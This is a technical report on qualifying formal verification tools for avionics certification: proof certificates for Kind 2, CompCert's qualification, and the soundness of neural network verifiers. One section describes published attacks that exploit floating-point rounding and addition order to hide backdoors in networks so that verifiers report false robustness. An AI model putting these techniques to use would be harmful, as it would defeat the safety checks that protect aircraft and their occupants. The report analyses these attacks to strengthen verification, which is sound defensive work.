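| Model | *k* | Proving the property | Generating the certificate | Checking it with an SMT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBS | 26 | 806 | 866 | 2,036 |
| Leader_Selection | 41 | 1,247 | 1,026 | 4,049 |
| Pilot_Flying | 52 | 3,342 | 5,581 | 10,628 |

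In each case, checking took at least two and a half times as long as proving. For the last model, the certificate added about four and a half hours to a proof that took 56 minutes, and these times do not include the LFSC proof. The high values of *k* are probably part of the reason checking was slow, and the later improvements to simplification may help. The comparison with JKind can also be slow. It took 36 seconds for a model of a microwave oven, although Kind 2 had proved the original property in under three seconds.

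These times seem tolerable for certification. A team needs the final certificate only when it is ready to claim credit, and a few hours of computing cost much less than a few days of an engineer's time. The 40% of properties without a complete proof are a bigger problem. The team must state in its plan how it will satisfy each objective, but it can't be sure in advance which proofs the tools will produce in full. It would need a backup means of verification, or a qualified model checker as well.

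### What qualifying the checker saves

If the LFSC checker verifies Kind 2's answers, the applicant can argue that only the checker needs qualification, because nobody relies on unverified output from Kind 2 or CVC4. Wagner and colleagues investigated whether this approach would be feasible under DO-330.

How much work it saves probably depends on the qualification level. At TQL-5, where the evidence comes from the user, the size of the program makes little difference. The applicant might even do slightly more work, since the TOR would have to cover proof files and rules that the engineers never look at. At TQL-4, somebody has to produce tool requirements and evidence about the architecture, which is a reasonable project for 5,300 lines of code but may be hopeless for a major SMT solver.

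A small checker also changes much less often than a model checker. Kind 2's developers could add an engine or fix a bug without affecting the checker's qualification, as long as the proof format and rules stayed the same. But the rules may change, because they come from the solver. The solver changed from CVC4 to cvc5, and the current manual lists different rule files from those in the 2016 paper.

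The gain in confidence is clearer than the saving, because the checker examines the proof about the aircraft's own model instead of a sample of test models. An error in a proof engine could cause a wrong "verified" only if the checker also accepted an invalid proof or a trust step hid the error. This partly closes the gap Cofer saw between what qualification requires and what would give real assurance. It also makes it easier to show that the method is sound, as DO-333 requires, because the applicant can justify the induction principle and a short list of rules instead of every algorithm in Kind 2.

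### Kestrel's two tools and the problem of chains

Kestrel Technology led the other NASA study, with Honeywell Aerospace and the research firm SIFT as subcontractors. According to NASA, the team simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, Kestrel's own abstract interpretation engine for static analysis tools. NASA published these case study files as well, so an applicant can find an example for two of the three families of formal analysis that DO-333 recognises.

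Certificates would be harder to use with CodeHawk than with Kind 2. A second program could check the ranges that abstract interpretation computes, since they form an invariant of the analyzed program. But the checker would need rules for C's pointers, memory and floating-point numbers. For a tool without certificates, the applicant has to rely on tests and on whatever the developer can supply.

The study also looked into reducing the risk when several tools form a chain. In Airbus's proofs, for example, Frama-C's result depends on the solver, and the proof of each function may depend on Astrée having ruled out invalid pointers. Each tool could meet its own requirements and the chain could still fail if Frama-C assumed something about the program that Astrée had not checked. To prevent this, the TOR for each tool would have to state its assumptions, and an engineer would have to compare the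 assumptions of one tool with the results of the other.

Proof certificates can reduce the number of tools in a chain that have to be trusted. Kind 2, the SMT solver and the LFSC checker run one after another, and the LFSC checker checks what the other two produced. When two analysers each supply half of an argument, no tool checks both results unless they are combined in a single proof.

### Commercial qualification kits

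Most applicants who qualify a verification tool will start from a vendor's kit. AbsInt's tools, including Astrée, aiT and StackAnalyzer, are a good example because Airbus has used several of them.

AbsInt's product factsheet *Qualification Support Kit* describes a kit with two main components. One specifies what the tool has to do in its operational context, which corresponds roughly to the Tool Operational Requirements (TOR). The other is a set of test cases that show whether the tool does it. Each tool also has a safety manual, which AbsInt says describes the qualification data DO-330 requires and explains how the kit and a separate set of reports cover that data.

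The user's team has to run the tests itself, because DO-330 applies to the tool as installed in the project's own environment. AbsInt's *Release notes* for version 25.04 mention a new graphical interface for these runs and eight additional kits. AbsInt publishes major releases twice a year, so a project that lasts several years must either keep an old version or repeat at least part of the qualification. Repeating it takes much less work than it did for Alt-Ergo, because the vendor updates the kit and the tests are mostly automated.

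AbsInt also lists eight DO-333 objectives to which the three tools can contribute, from the compatibility of the high-level requirements with the target computer to the robustness of the executable code. For example, proving that the code has no run-time errors covers only part of the objective that source code be accurate and consistent, and the applicant has to supply the rest.

A qualification kit doesn't provide much evidence that "verified" answers are true, because its tests cover only a finite sample of cases, which the vendor chose. It mainly saves each customer from writing the same documents. Its requirements are also more likely to be sensible, because many project teams and some authorities will have read them.

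### CompCert and the ATR 42/72

The developers of the C compiler CompCert proved the compiler itself correct, an approach that Mebsout and Tinelli rejected for model checkers. The computer-checked proof shows that the generated code behaves exactly as the semantics of the source program prescribes. This is very close to the property preservation that DO-333 requires.

In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been "successfully qualified" for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation for the ATR 42 and ATR 72. According to the project, this was the first time an applicant could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler on critical avionics software. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, developed the qualification with guidance from Airbus.

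According to AbsInt's own announcement, which appears in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, the credit is for supporting the objective of verifying property preservation, even when CompCert optimises the code. Proofs about the source code can then replace some of the tests that would otherwise show that the executable code complies with its low-level requirements and is robust.

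The optimisation matters because projects usually trace object code back to the source, which becomes difficult once a compiler rearranges the program. Projects that rely on tracing therefore tend to give up some speed. Airbus had long been interested in this. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues (three of the five were from Airbus) evaluated CompCert for level A flight control software and compared the worst-case execution time of its code with that of code from the compiler then in use.

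Neither announcement gives the tool qualification level. A compiler's output becomes part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 applies if nobody verifies that output. That would mean TQL-1 for level A software and TQL-2 for level B. AbsInt says only that its qualification kit is an advance for compilers "at the highest assurance levels". It describes in general what applicants can do with the credit, but doesn't say which tests, if any, the ATR project dropped.

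The machine-checked proof seems to have mattered a great deal, since it bears directly on the objective for which AbsInt claims credit. It did not replace the rest of qualification, which the CompCert project calls "a huge effort". There are good technical reasons for that, because the proof leaves several things open:

- It starts from a formal semantics of C, which could itself be wrong. If the semantics defined some operator incorrectly, the compiler would faithfully translate programs into code that did the wrong thing.
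- It doesn't cover every part of the compiler. In its notes on version 3.13, the project mentions fixing minor issues in the "unverified C front-end".
- It doesn't cover the other programs involved in a build. As AbsInt's *CompCert C Compiler* explains, the user has to provide a preprocessor, an assembler and a linker.

Testing can find mistakes in all three places. AbsInt has tested its verified compiler with SuperTest, a commercial test suite for compilers. Its chief executive, Christian Ferdinand, says that the company doesn't expect to find bugs in the verified part, but that the tests give confidence that the formal semantics of C is correct. He adds that qualification requires testing anyway.

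*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes the compiler's earlier qualification under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear power plants. Even so, the ATR qualification came 18 years after the compiler's first public release in 2008.

This precedent is stronger than the NASA studies because it concerns a real aircraft computer. However, its support for formal methods is easy to overstate, because a compiler has one specification that stays the same for decades, and one theorem covers every program it translates. Few verification tools have such a stable specification.

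### Research tools that keep changing

The 2026 survey *ESBMC* describes a model checker for C and several other languages. One of the survey's authors founded the tool and leads its development. The survey lists 43 awards from international competitions for verification and testing tools and reports a deployment at the defence company Lockheed Martin, but it names compliance with safety standards as an open challenge, along with scalability and counterexamples that are hard to understand.

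The survey's history of ESBMC suggests why qualification in particular would be difficult. The tool has changed so much that a qualification package from 2012 would describe little of the current program. ESBMC began in 2009 as a checker for embedded C, built on infrastructure shared with another model checker, CBMC. Its developers have since replaced or extended virtually every component of that shared core, and they re-engineered almost everything again for version 5.0 in 2018. By version 7.7, in 2025, the tool had nine front ends for different programming languages and could choose automatically among six SMT solvers. More recently, the developers have connected it to large language models that repair code and suggest invariants.

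Annual competitions encourage developers to keep changing ESBMC, since they reward solving more problems faster than last year, but qualification is easier if the program stays the same. Choosing the solver automatically is an advantage in a competition, but an applicant for qualification would have to account for six solvers instead of one. The applicant would also have to specify which kind of result counts, because ESBMC can do both bounded model checking and *k*-induction.

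An applicant could freeze one version of a tool, disable everything the project doesn't need and qualify what is left, as Inria did with Alt-Ergo. The project would then have to requalify the tool to get later bug fixes, and keep checking whether newly reported bugs affect the frozen version. This work needs funding, and a university group has little reason to do it unpaid, because a qualification package for an old version produces neither papers nor awards.

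Certificates might suit such a tool better, since its developers could keep changing it without changing the checker. ESBMC uses *k*-induction, so in principle it could produce certificates like Kind 2's. The conversion to formulas would be the hard part, because Kind 2 has one input language and can be compared with an independent tool, whereas ESBMC would need a convincing check for each language in which an applicant wanted credit.

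## Whether neural network verifiers are sound in method and in code

The leading neural network verifiers use mathematically sound methods, but their code is harder to trust because most of them round numbers as they compute, and so do the networks they analyse. An applicant would have to address both sources of rounding, as well as ordinary bugs, before relying on a "verified" answer.

### Linear bounds on a small network

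A network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units is enough to show how the main method works:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

At least one unit is always zero, and *y* is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose the property is *y* ≤ 1.5. Interval analysis bounds each unit separately between 0 and 1, which puts *y* in [0, 2], so it returns "unknown". The separate bounds don't capture the fact that the two units can't both be large.

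Linear bound propagation keeps this fact by recording how each unit depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line from its left end, at height 0, to its right end, at height 1. The same holds for ReLU(−*x*) with the line reversed:

- ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2
- ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2

When the verifier adds these, *x* cancels and leaves *y* ≤ 1. That is the exact maximum, and it proves the property.

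Any line *a*·*z* with a slope *a* between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(*z*). Using slope *a* for the first unit and *b* for the second gives *y* ≥ (*a* − *b*)*x*. Equal slopes give *y* ≥ 0, which is the true minimum, while *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 give only *y* ≥ *x*, and so *y* ≥ −1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the permitted range gives a true bound, so a poor search makes the tool less precise but not unsound.

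If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. Here it could treat *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0 separately. In each case both units are linear, so the bounds become exact. Splitting is sound as long as the cases together cover every input.

### The theorem and its assumption

The same reasoning works for networks of any size. Let *z* be the input to a hidden unit. Suppose that for every unit the verifier has an interval containing all possible values of *z*, and two linear functions that stay below and above the unit's activation function throughout that interval. The soundness theorem says that the verifier can then compute linear functions *L* and *U* of the network's input such that

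*L*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *U*(*x*) for every *x* in the input set *X*.

The proof starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces each unit with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit with a negative weight by its lower line. These replacements can't make the sum smaller. The result is a weighted sum of the inputs to that layer, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's units, so the verifier can repeat the step until the bound depends only on *x*. If each network input has its own fixed range, the largest value of *U* is easy to find.

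An applicant could fit this proof on a page, which would make DO-333's requirement to justify the method fairly easy to meet. But every inequality in the proof assumes exact real arithmetic. Urban and Miné accept that a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of a program, such as one that uses real numbers instead of floating-point numbers, provided its developers state this limit explicitly. They also conclude from the tools already used on avionics software that this industry wants soundness to cover floating-point computation.

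### How the order of addition changes an output

Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, stores 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2^53, the numbers it can represent are 2 apart. The sum 2^53 + 1 falls between two of them, and the default rounding rule takes it back down to 2^53. Therefore:

- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

In single precision, the 32-bit format, the same thing happens at 2^24.

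The small example shows the effect on a network if we add a final unit that outputs *y* + 2^53 − 2^53. In exact arithmetic this equals *y*, so a sound method can prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever *x* is between 0.5 and 1. A computer gets 0 for all of those inputs if it adds from left to right, but gets the right answer if it cancels the two large numbers first.

Network designers don't usually choose the order of addition. A software library may split a long sum across processor cores, and the split can depend on the hardware, the library version and how many inputs the program handles at once. In some environments the order varies from run to run.

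Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could compute. The gap between the two resembles the gap between source code and binary, for which DO-333 requires a property preservation argument.

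### Attacks that exploit rounding

Researchers first exploited rounding errors with deliberate attacks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked two kinds of verifier. For a complete verifier, they searched a trained network for inputs that disproved the verifier's claims of robustness (that no small change to an input would change the network's classification). For an incomplete verifier, they constructed a network whose architecture and weights caused the verifier to return a wrong result.

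The attack on the trained network is more worrying for aviation because nobody had tampered with the network. Szász and colleagues note that the method works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) describes an attack that exploits rounding errors in the verifier. Some verifiers represent the on or off state of each ReLU as an integer variable and use a general-purpose optimiser to check whether any combination violates the property. The attack hides a backdoor in a network and relies on numerical errors in the optimiser to conceal it. When Szász and colleagues tried this attack on several verifiers, it fooled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation. DeepPoly and DeepZ, which only propagate bounds, found the backdoor, as did the 64-bit configurations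 of α,β-CROWN.

In 2025, Szász and colleagues built attacks that instead exploit rounding in the deployed network. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added a "detector" unit whose output depends only on how the computer performs the arithmetic. When the detector gives the unwanted value, it activates a backdoor that shifts every answer to a wrong class. In the table, *ω* stands for 2^53 or 2^24, depending on the precision.

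| Network | What the detector adds up, from left to right | Environments in which the backdoor opened | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | *ω* + 1 − *ω* | The 32-bit or the 64-bit one, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | *ω* in four parts, then 1, then −*ω* in four parts, all repeated 15 times | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 1/256, then *ω*, then −*ω* | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
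| Order3 | 512 ones, then *ω*, then −*ω* | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The eight environments combined two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, with two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. On a graphics processor (GPU) under PyTorch, the Order1 network had an accuracy of 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time, so an engineer who tested it only in batches of ten would have missed the problem.

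The team then used the verifiers to check whether the networks were robust around each of 100 test images. The complete verifiers reported that the unmodified network was robust around 97 of them. Most of the verifiers that missed a backdoor also reported 97 for the modified network. MIPVerify and MN-BaB caught Order1 partly by luck, only because their own computations happened to open the backdoor.

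These results disprove practical soundness for every verifier the team tested. They are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary network would be affected. The backdoors need enormous weights, which training would not normally produce, and the team concedes that anyone who inspected the weights would notice them. Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's output only slightly, which matters when a property holds by a very thin margin. But DO-333 requires a method that *never* asserts a false property, so an applicant would have to state and justify an assumption that excludes networks with such backdoors, for example a limit on the size of the weights.

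### Which tools have changed

Some of the tools in these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and ERAN (the framework that contains DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono) did not compete in VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years. Szász and colleagues found that its bounding code ignored numerical errors completely. The tool has improved since, but in their 2026 description its team said only that it runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and did not claim that it accounts for rounding.

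PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues did not test it. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), PyRAT's developers promise "floating-point soundness" without restriction. The 2026 description limits this promise to ordinary processors (CPUs), although PyRAT now also uses GPUs. Urban and Miné ask for explicit limits of this kind, and an applicant would have to write this one into the tool's operational requirements.

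Aviation engineers can already get α,β-CROWN through a commercial product. The page for MathWorks' *AI Verification* lists an interface to it and an example that applies it to networks for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system. It also lists a certification example that uses the company's DO Qualification Kit for a runway sign classifier.

### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP is the largest public record of how these tools behave. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, or its answer is counted as incorrect.

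Even with the penalty, guessing "verified" raises a tool's expected score if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. A wrong "verified" is also penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample.

In 2026, thirteen tools tried some or all of the 3,373 instances in the regular track.

| Tool | Place | Accepted "verified" answers | Accepted counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
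| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 7 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 8 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
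| Agate | 13 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column counts missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false "verified" answers. For example, Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made it output invalid counterexamples. The other tools received 180 penalties against about 24,000 accepted answers, or roughly 0.7%. Most of these penalties came from one benchmark of small text classifiers, where NeuralSAT received 86 and nnenum 54.

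On the ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances, with 139 properties verified, 47 violated and no penalties. PyRAT tracks sets of values differently from α,β-CROWN, so their agreement is some evidence against coding errors. The agreement doesn't show that a particular aircraft computer would run the networks within the proved bounds.

As with qualification tests, a clean record is weak evidence that a verifier makes no rare errors. A "verified" result can be wrong only if the property is false, and only about 1,200 instances in the regular track have a confirmed counterexample.

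A tool's score reveals little about how it was developed. Vibecheck, for example, came second overall without a penalty, and its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An applicant would have to provide evidence about the development process at TQL-4, but not at TQL-5.

The score also does not show whether a tool's method is sound. SobolBox samples the network at well-spread points and then searches for its largest and smallest outputs. If it finds no violation of the property, it may answer "verified". Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The method is a much better version of the endpoint checker discussed earlier, and DO-333 would exclude it for the same reason. Yet SobolBox gave 204 accepted "verified" answers, received only two penalties and earned full marks on two benchmarks.

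NNV mostly uses sound methods, but it can also use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An applicant would have to disable conformal prediction.

The results on small vision transformers, a kind of image classifier, are the hardest to interpret. ACT verified all 200 properties, α,β-CROWN verified 123, and no other tool verified more than 111. ACT may have a better technique for these networks, or some of its extra answers may be wrong. We can't tell which from the scores because nobody found a counterexample. The team that proposed the benchmark had removed the instances for which an attack could find a counterexample, and warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

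### Benchmarks with known or hidden answers

The obvious way to test a verifier's soundness is to run it on problems whose answers are already known. SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, does this with 100 random Boolean formulas, half of which are known to be satisfiable. Manino converts each formula into a network with one hidden layer that can produce a particular pattern of outputs exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

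Four tools solved all 100 instances. CORA solved 99 and received one penalty. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline tool, received 14 penalties.

The other test is SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. It follows an earlier benchmark, *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou et al., 2024). The usual way to look for a counterexample is projected gradient descent, which starts from an input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. SoundnessBench contains synthetic properties with counterexamples that this search rarely finds. It can therefore expose a tool that reports "verified" because its own search failed or its bounds are wrong.

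| Tool | "Verified" | Counterexamples found | Penalties | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

The competition score ranks PyRAT and CORA well below α,β-CROWN here, but their results are arguably better for certification. They missed most of the hidden counterexamples, but in those cases they gave no answer instead of a wrong "verified". The single penalty for α,β-CROWN should be explained before anyone uses the tool for certification credit, because the published scores do not show whether it was for a false "verified" or only for a faulty counterexample.

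SoundnessBench is small, with 60 instances on two simple networks. Developers can also fix the bugs that a public benchmark exposes, which improves their tool but makes a later result with no errors weaker evidence that the tool is sound.

### Bugs, rounding and unclear meanings

A verifier can give a wrong answer because of a coding bug, rounding, or a disagreement about what the query means. Agate's faulty counterexamples came from an acknowledged bug. In most other cases, outsiders can't easily tell which of these was the cause.

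SuperSimple's 14 penalties on SAT ReLU could have more than one cause. A formula has a solution if some input makes one output at least 1 and the other at most 0. Solutions lie right at these limits, so a tiny rounding error can make the tool miss one. The tool might also have found inputs that came close to satisfying the conditions but didn't satisfy them exactly. Someone would have to examine each case to find the cause.

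Even in the small example, a difference in interpretation could lead two tools to opposite results, both correct under the rules of earlier editions of VNN-COMP. The property *y* ≤ 1 is true for *x* between −1 and 1, so one tool could prove it. But those rules allowed counterexamples to break the conditions by a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could refute the property with *x* = 1.0001, which gives *y* = 1.0001.

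The 2026 organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They also run every proposed counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks stored in the common ONNX format. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that answered "verified". Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both earn full points.

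The language for stating properties was another source of confusion. Ladner and colleagues explain that its first version, VNN-LIB, had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different input. Agate's parser, for example, did not support strict inequalities. A parser that read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to" would accept an input that gives *y* = 1 as a counterexample to *y* ≤ 1. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict typing and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. Every benchmark in the regular track had a version in the new format.

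This brings the properties much closer to DO-333's requirement that a formal notation have one precise meaning. The network's meaning is still ambiguous. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so it doesn't compute the real-number function that many verifiers analyse. The organisers run the runtime on whichever type of machine the tool's developers chose, so a borderline counterexample could in principle pass on one machine and fail on another. An applicant would have to state whether the proof concerns the real-number function or the network as run on a particular computer.

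### Outward rounding

The oldest way to handle rounding errors inside the verifier is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact result. MIPVerify does this in its interval calculations, and the ERAN tools add further error terms.

The intervals become slightly wider at each step, so the tool will return "unknown" a little more often. The loss of speed is probably a bigger problem, because the fastest verifiers depend on GPU routines for multiplying large matrices, and these routines normally round to the nearest representable number. A developer has to replace them or add a safe margin to their results. The soundness claim for PyRAT covers only CPUs, which suggests that this is still difficult.

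Outward rounding doesn't make a verifier practically sound, as Szász and colleagues prove with a sum of three numbers. If the verifier adds 1 + 1 + 2^53 from left to right, every step is exact, and its interval contains only 2^53 + 2. A computer that starts with 2^53 and adds 1 twice rounds away both ones and gets 2^53, which is outside the interval. The verifier's interval therefore correctly bounds the sum in real arithmetic but not the output of the deployed network.

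### Analysing the deployed arithmetic

Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis is practically sound if the deployed computer always adds in the same known order and the verifier follows that order. At each addition, the computer's two numbers lie inside the verifier's two intervals, so the rounded sum lies inside the verifier's outward-rounded interval for that sum.

This suits avionics better than most fields, because manufacturers closely control the target computer and its software. They would have to fix the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every sum, make sure the compiler preserved them, and repeat the analysis if any of them changed. They might also have to give up some parallel processing.

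However, interval analysis alone could not prove *y* ≤ 1.5 for the small network. The linear bounds succeeded because *x* cancelled between two units, but the deployed network never performs that cancellation. A verifier can combine interval analysis with linear bounds by treating each rounded operation as an exact one plus a small, bounded error. ERAN's error terms, taken from earlier work by Miné, follow this idea. In the small example, the linear bounds leave a margin of 0.5 below the limit, which is far larger than the rounding error could be.

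When the order is unknown, Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally intractable. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't reliably find it. But a verifier doesn't need the exact extreme, only a safe overestimate. A standard result in numerical analysis says that when a computer multiplies *n* weights by *n* inputs and adds the products in any order, the error is at most about

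*n* · *u* · (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where *u* is 2^−53 in double precision and 2^−24 in single precision.

For the Order3 detector, this bound allows an error of about 1,028 around the true value of 512. That range includes 0, the value that opens the backdoor, so a verifier using the bound would not have missed the backdoor. For a more typical unit with 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the possible error is about 0.006 in single precision and 10⁻¹¹ in double precision. The single-precision errors could become a problem as they pass through many layers, but the double-precision errors would rarely matter.

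The bound covers only changes in the order of addition. Some libraries speed up image-processing layers by calculating different intermediate values, and these methods need their own error analysis. The bound still seems a reasonable basis for an applicant who can rule out such shortcuts but can't fix the order of addition.

### Quantised and fixed-point networks

The remaining option is to avoid floating-point numbers in the aircraft. A fixed-point network stores each value as a whole number of small units, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the computer can hold. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point networks a promising route to practically sound verification, because developers can keep the rounding error within a known bound.

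Overflow is easy to exclude for networks of moderate size. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in absolute value, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 hidden units.

However, the developer has to convert the network, check that it still performs well enough, and verify the converted version. The converted network's many small rounding steps also make its function jagged, which current verifiers handle less well than plain ReLU units. The VNN-COMP benchmark on traffic signs gives some idea of the difficulty, although its networks are an extreme case in which most weights are either 1 or −1. In 2026 no tool verified any of its 45 properties. α,β-CROWN showed that 36 were false by finding counterexamples, and the other nine remained open.

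None of these numerical remedies would catch an ordinary coding bug, such as a branch-and-bound routine that omits one of its cases. ACT provides a partial safeguard by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values at each stage lie inside its computed bounds. A value outside them reveals an error in the verifier. A more thorough safeguard would be to require tools to supply a proof with every "verified" answer, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

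## Neural network verifiers that produce checkable proofs

Some neural network verifiers can already produce a proof with each "verified" answer, as Kind 2 does for its models. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends producing such proofs because proving a small checker correct is far more practical than proving a whole verifier correct.

### A certificate for the small network

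The network from the previous section, *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) with *x* between −1 and 1, is small enough to certify by hand. The property is again *y* ≤ 1.5. The verifier assumes that *y* ≥ 1.5 for some *x* and looks for a contradiction.

As before, splitting on the sign of *x* makes both units linear, so the verifier needs only two cases.

If *x* ≥ 0, the first unit outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* = *x*. That gives three facts:

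- *y* − *x* = 0, from the network
- *x* ≤ 1, from the input range
- −*y* ≤ −1.5, from the assumption that the property fails

When we add them, *x* and *y* cancel, leaving 0 ≤ −0.5. This is false, so no *x* in this case violates the property. If *x* ≤ 0, then *y* = −*x*, and the same addition works with the sign of *x* reversed.

| Leaf | Facts | Multipliers | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* ≥ 0 | *y* − *x* = 0; *x* ≤ 1; −*y* ≤ −1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
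| *x* ≤ 0 | *y* + *x* = 0; −*x* ≤ 1; −*y* ≤ −1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

This table is the whole certificate, a tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf holds the multipliers that turn its facts into a contradiction. All the multipliers are 1 because the network is simple. If the first fact were 2*y* − 2*x* = 0, its multiplier would be 1/2.

Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a case has no solution. Suppose the inequalities are *Az* ≤ *b*, where *z* lists all the variables. Either some *z* satisfies all of them, or there is a list of multipliers *λ* with three properties, which *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives as the tests for a checker to run:

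1. *λ* ≥ 0, so that no inequality changes direction.
2. *λ*ᵀ*A* = 0, so that every variable cancels.
3. *λ*ᵀ*b* < 0, so that the sum reads "0 is at most a negative number".

(An equation counts as two inequalities, so its multiplier can have either sign.)

Multipliers that pass these tests prove there is no solution, because any *z* that satisfied every inequality would also satisfy their weighted sum, which is false. The converse, that such multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, is harder to prove. An applicant who relies only on accepted certificates doesn't need the converse, because it affects only whether the verifier can always find a certificate.

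A checker that supports more rules can accept shorter proofs. For example, adding the two upper lines from the previous section to the definition of *y* and to −*y* ≤ −1.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.5 again, this time without a split. But the checker then needs an additional rule stating that the lines lie above the graphs of the two units, and somebody has to justify that rule.

### Proof production in Marabou

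Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) knew of no network verifier that could prove its "verified" answers, so they added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou splits on ReLU units and solves the linear part of each case with Simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. If the program records these multiples, it already has the multipliers when it reaches a contradiction.

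The main complication is that Marabou tightens the ranges of variables repeatedly, often thousands of times in one run. Storing a separate proof of each new range would take too much memory, and most of the ranges aren't used in the final contradiction. Instead, Marabou keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one for its upper bound. It overwrites a list whenever its bound improves, so the memory needed doesn't depend on how many times it has tightened the ranges.

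Some deductions use the shape of ReLU and don't follow from any linear equation. In the case *x* ≥ 0, for example, the second unit outputs 0 because its input −*x* cannot be positive. Marabou records such a step as a lemma, with the multipliers that prove −*x* ≤ 0 and the name of the ReLU rule it applied. The checker accepts only rules on a fixed list.

The checker first confirms that the root of the proof tree matches the original question, then walks through the tree. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU unit in the network and updates the ranges for each branch. At each leaf, it forms the weighted sum of the equations and uses the ranges to compute the sum's largest possible value. If that value is negative, the leaf is a contradiction, because the equations require the sum to be 0. The checker doesn't need to search or divide.

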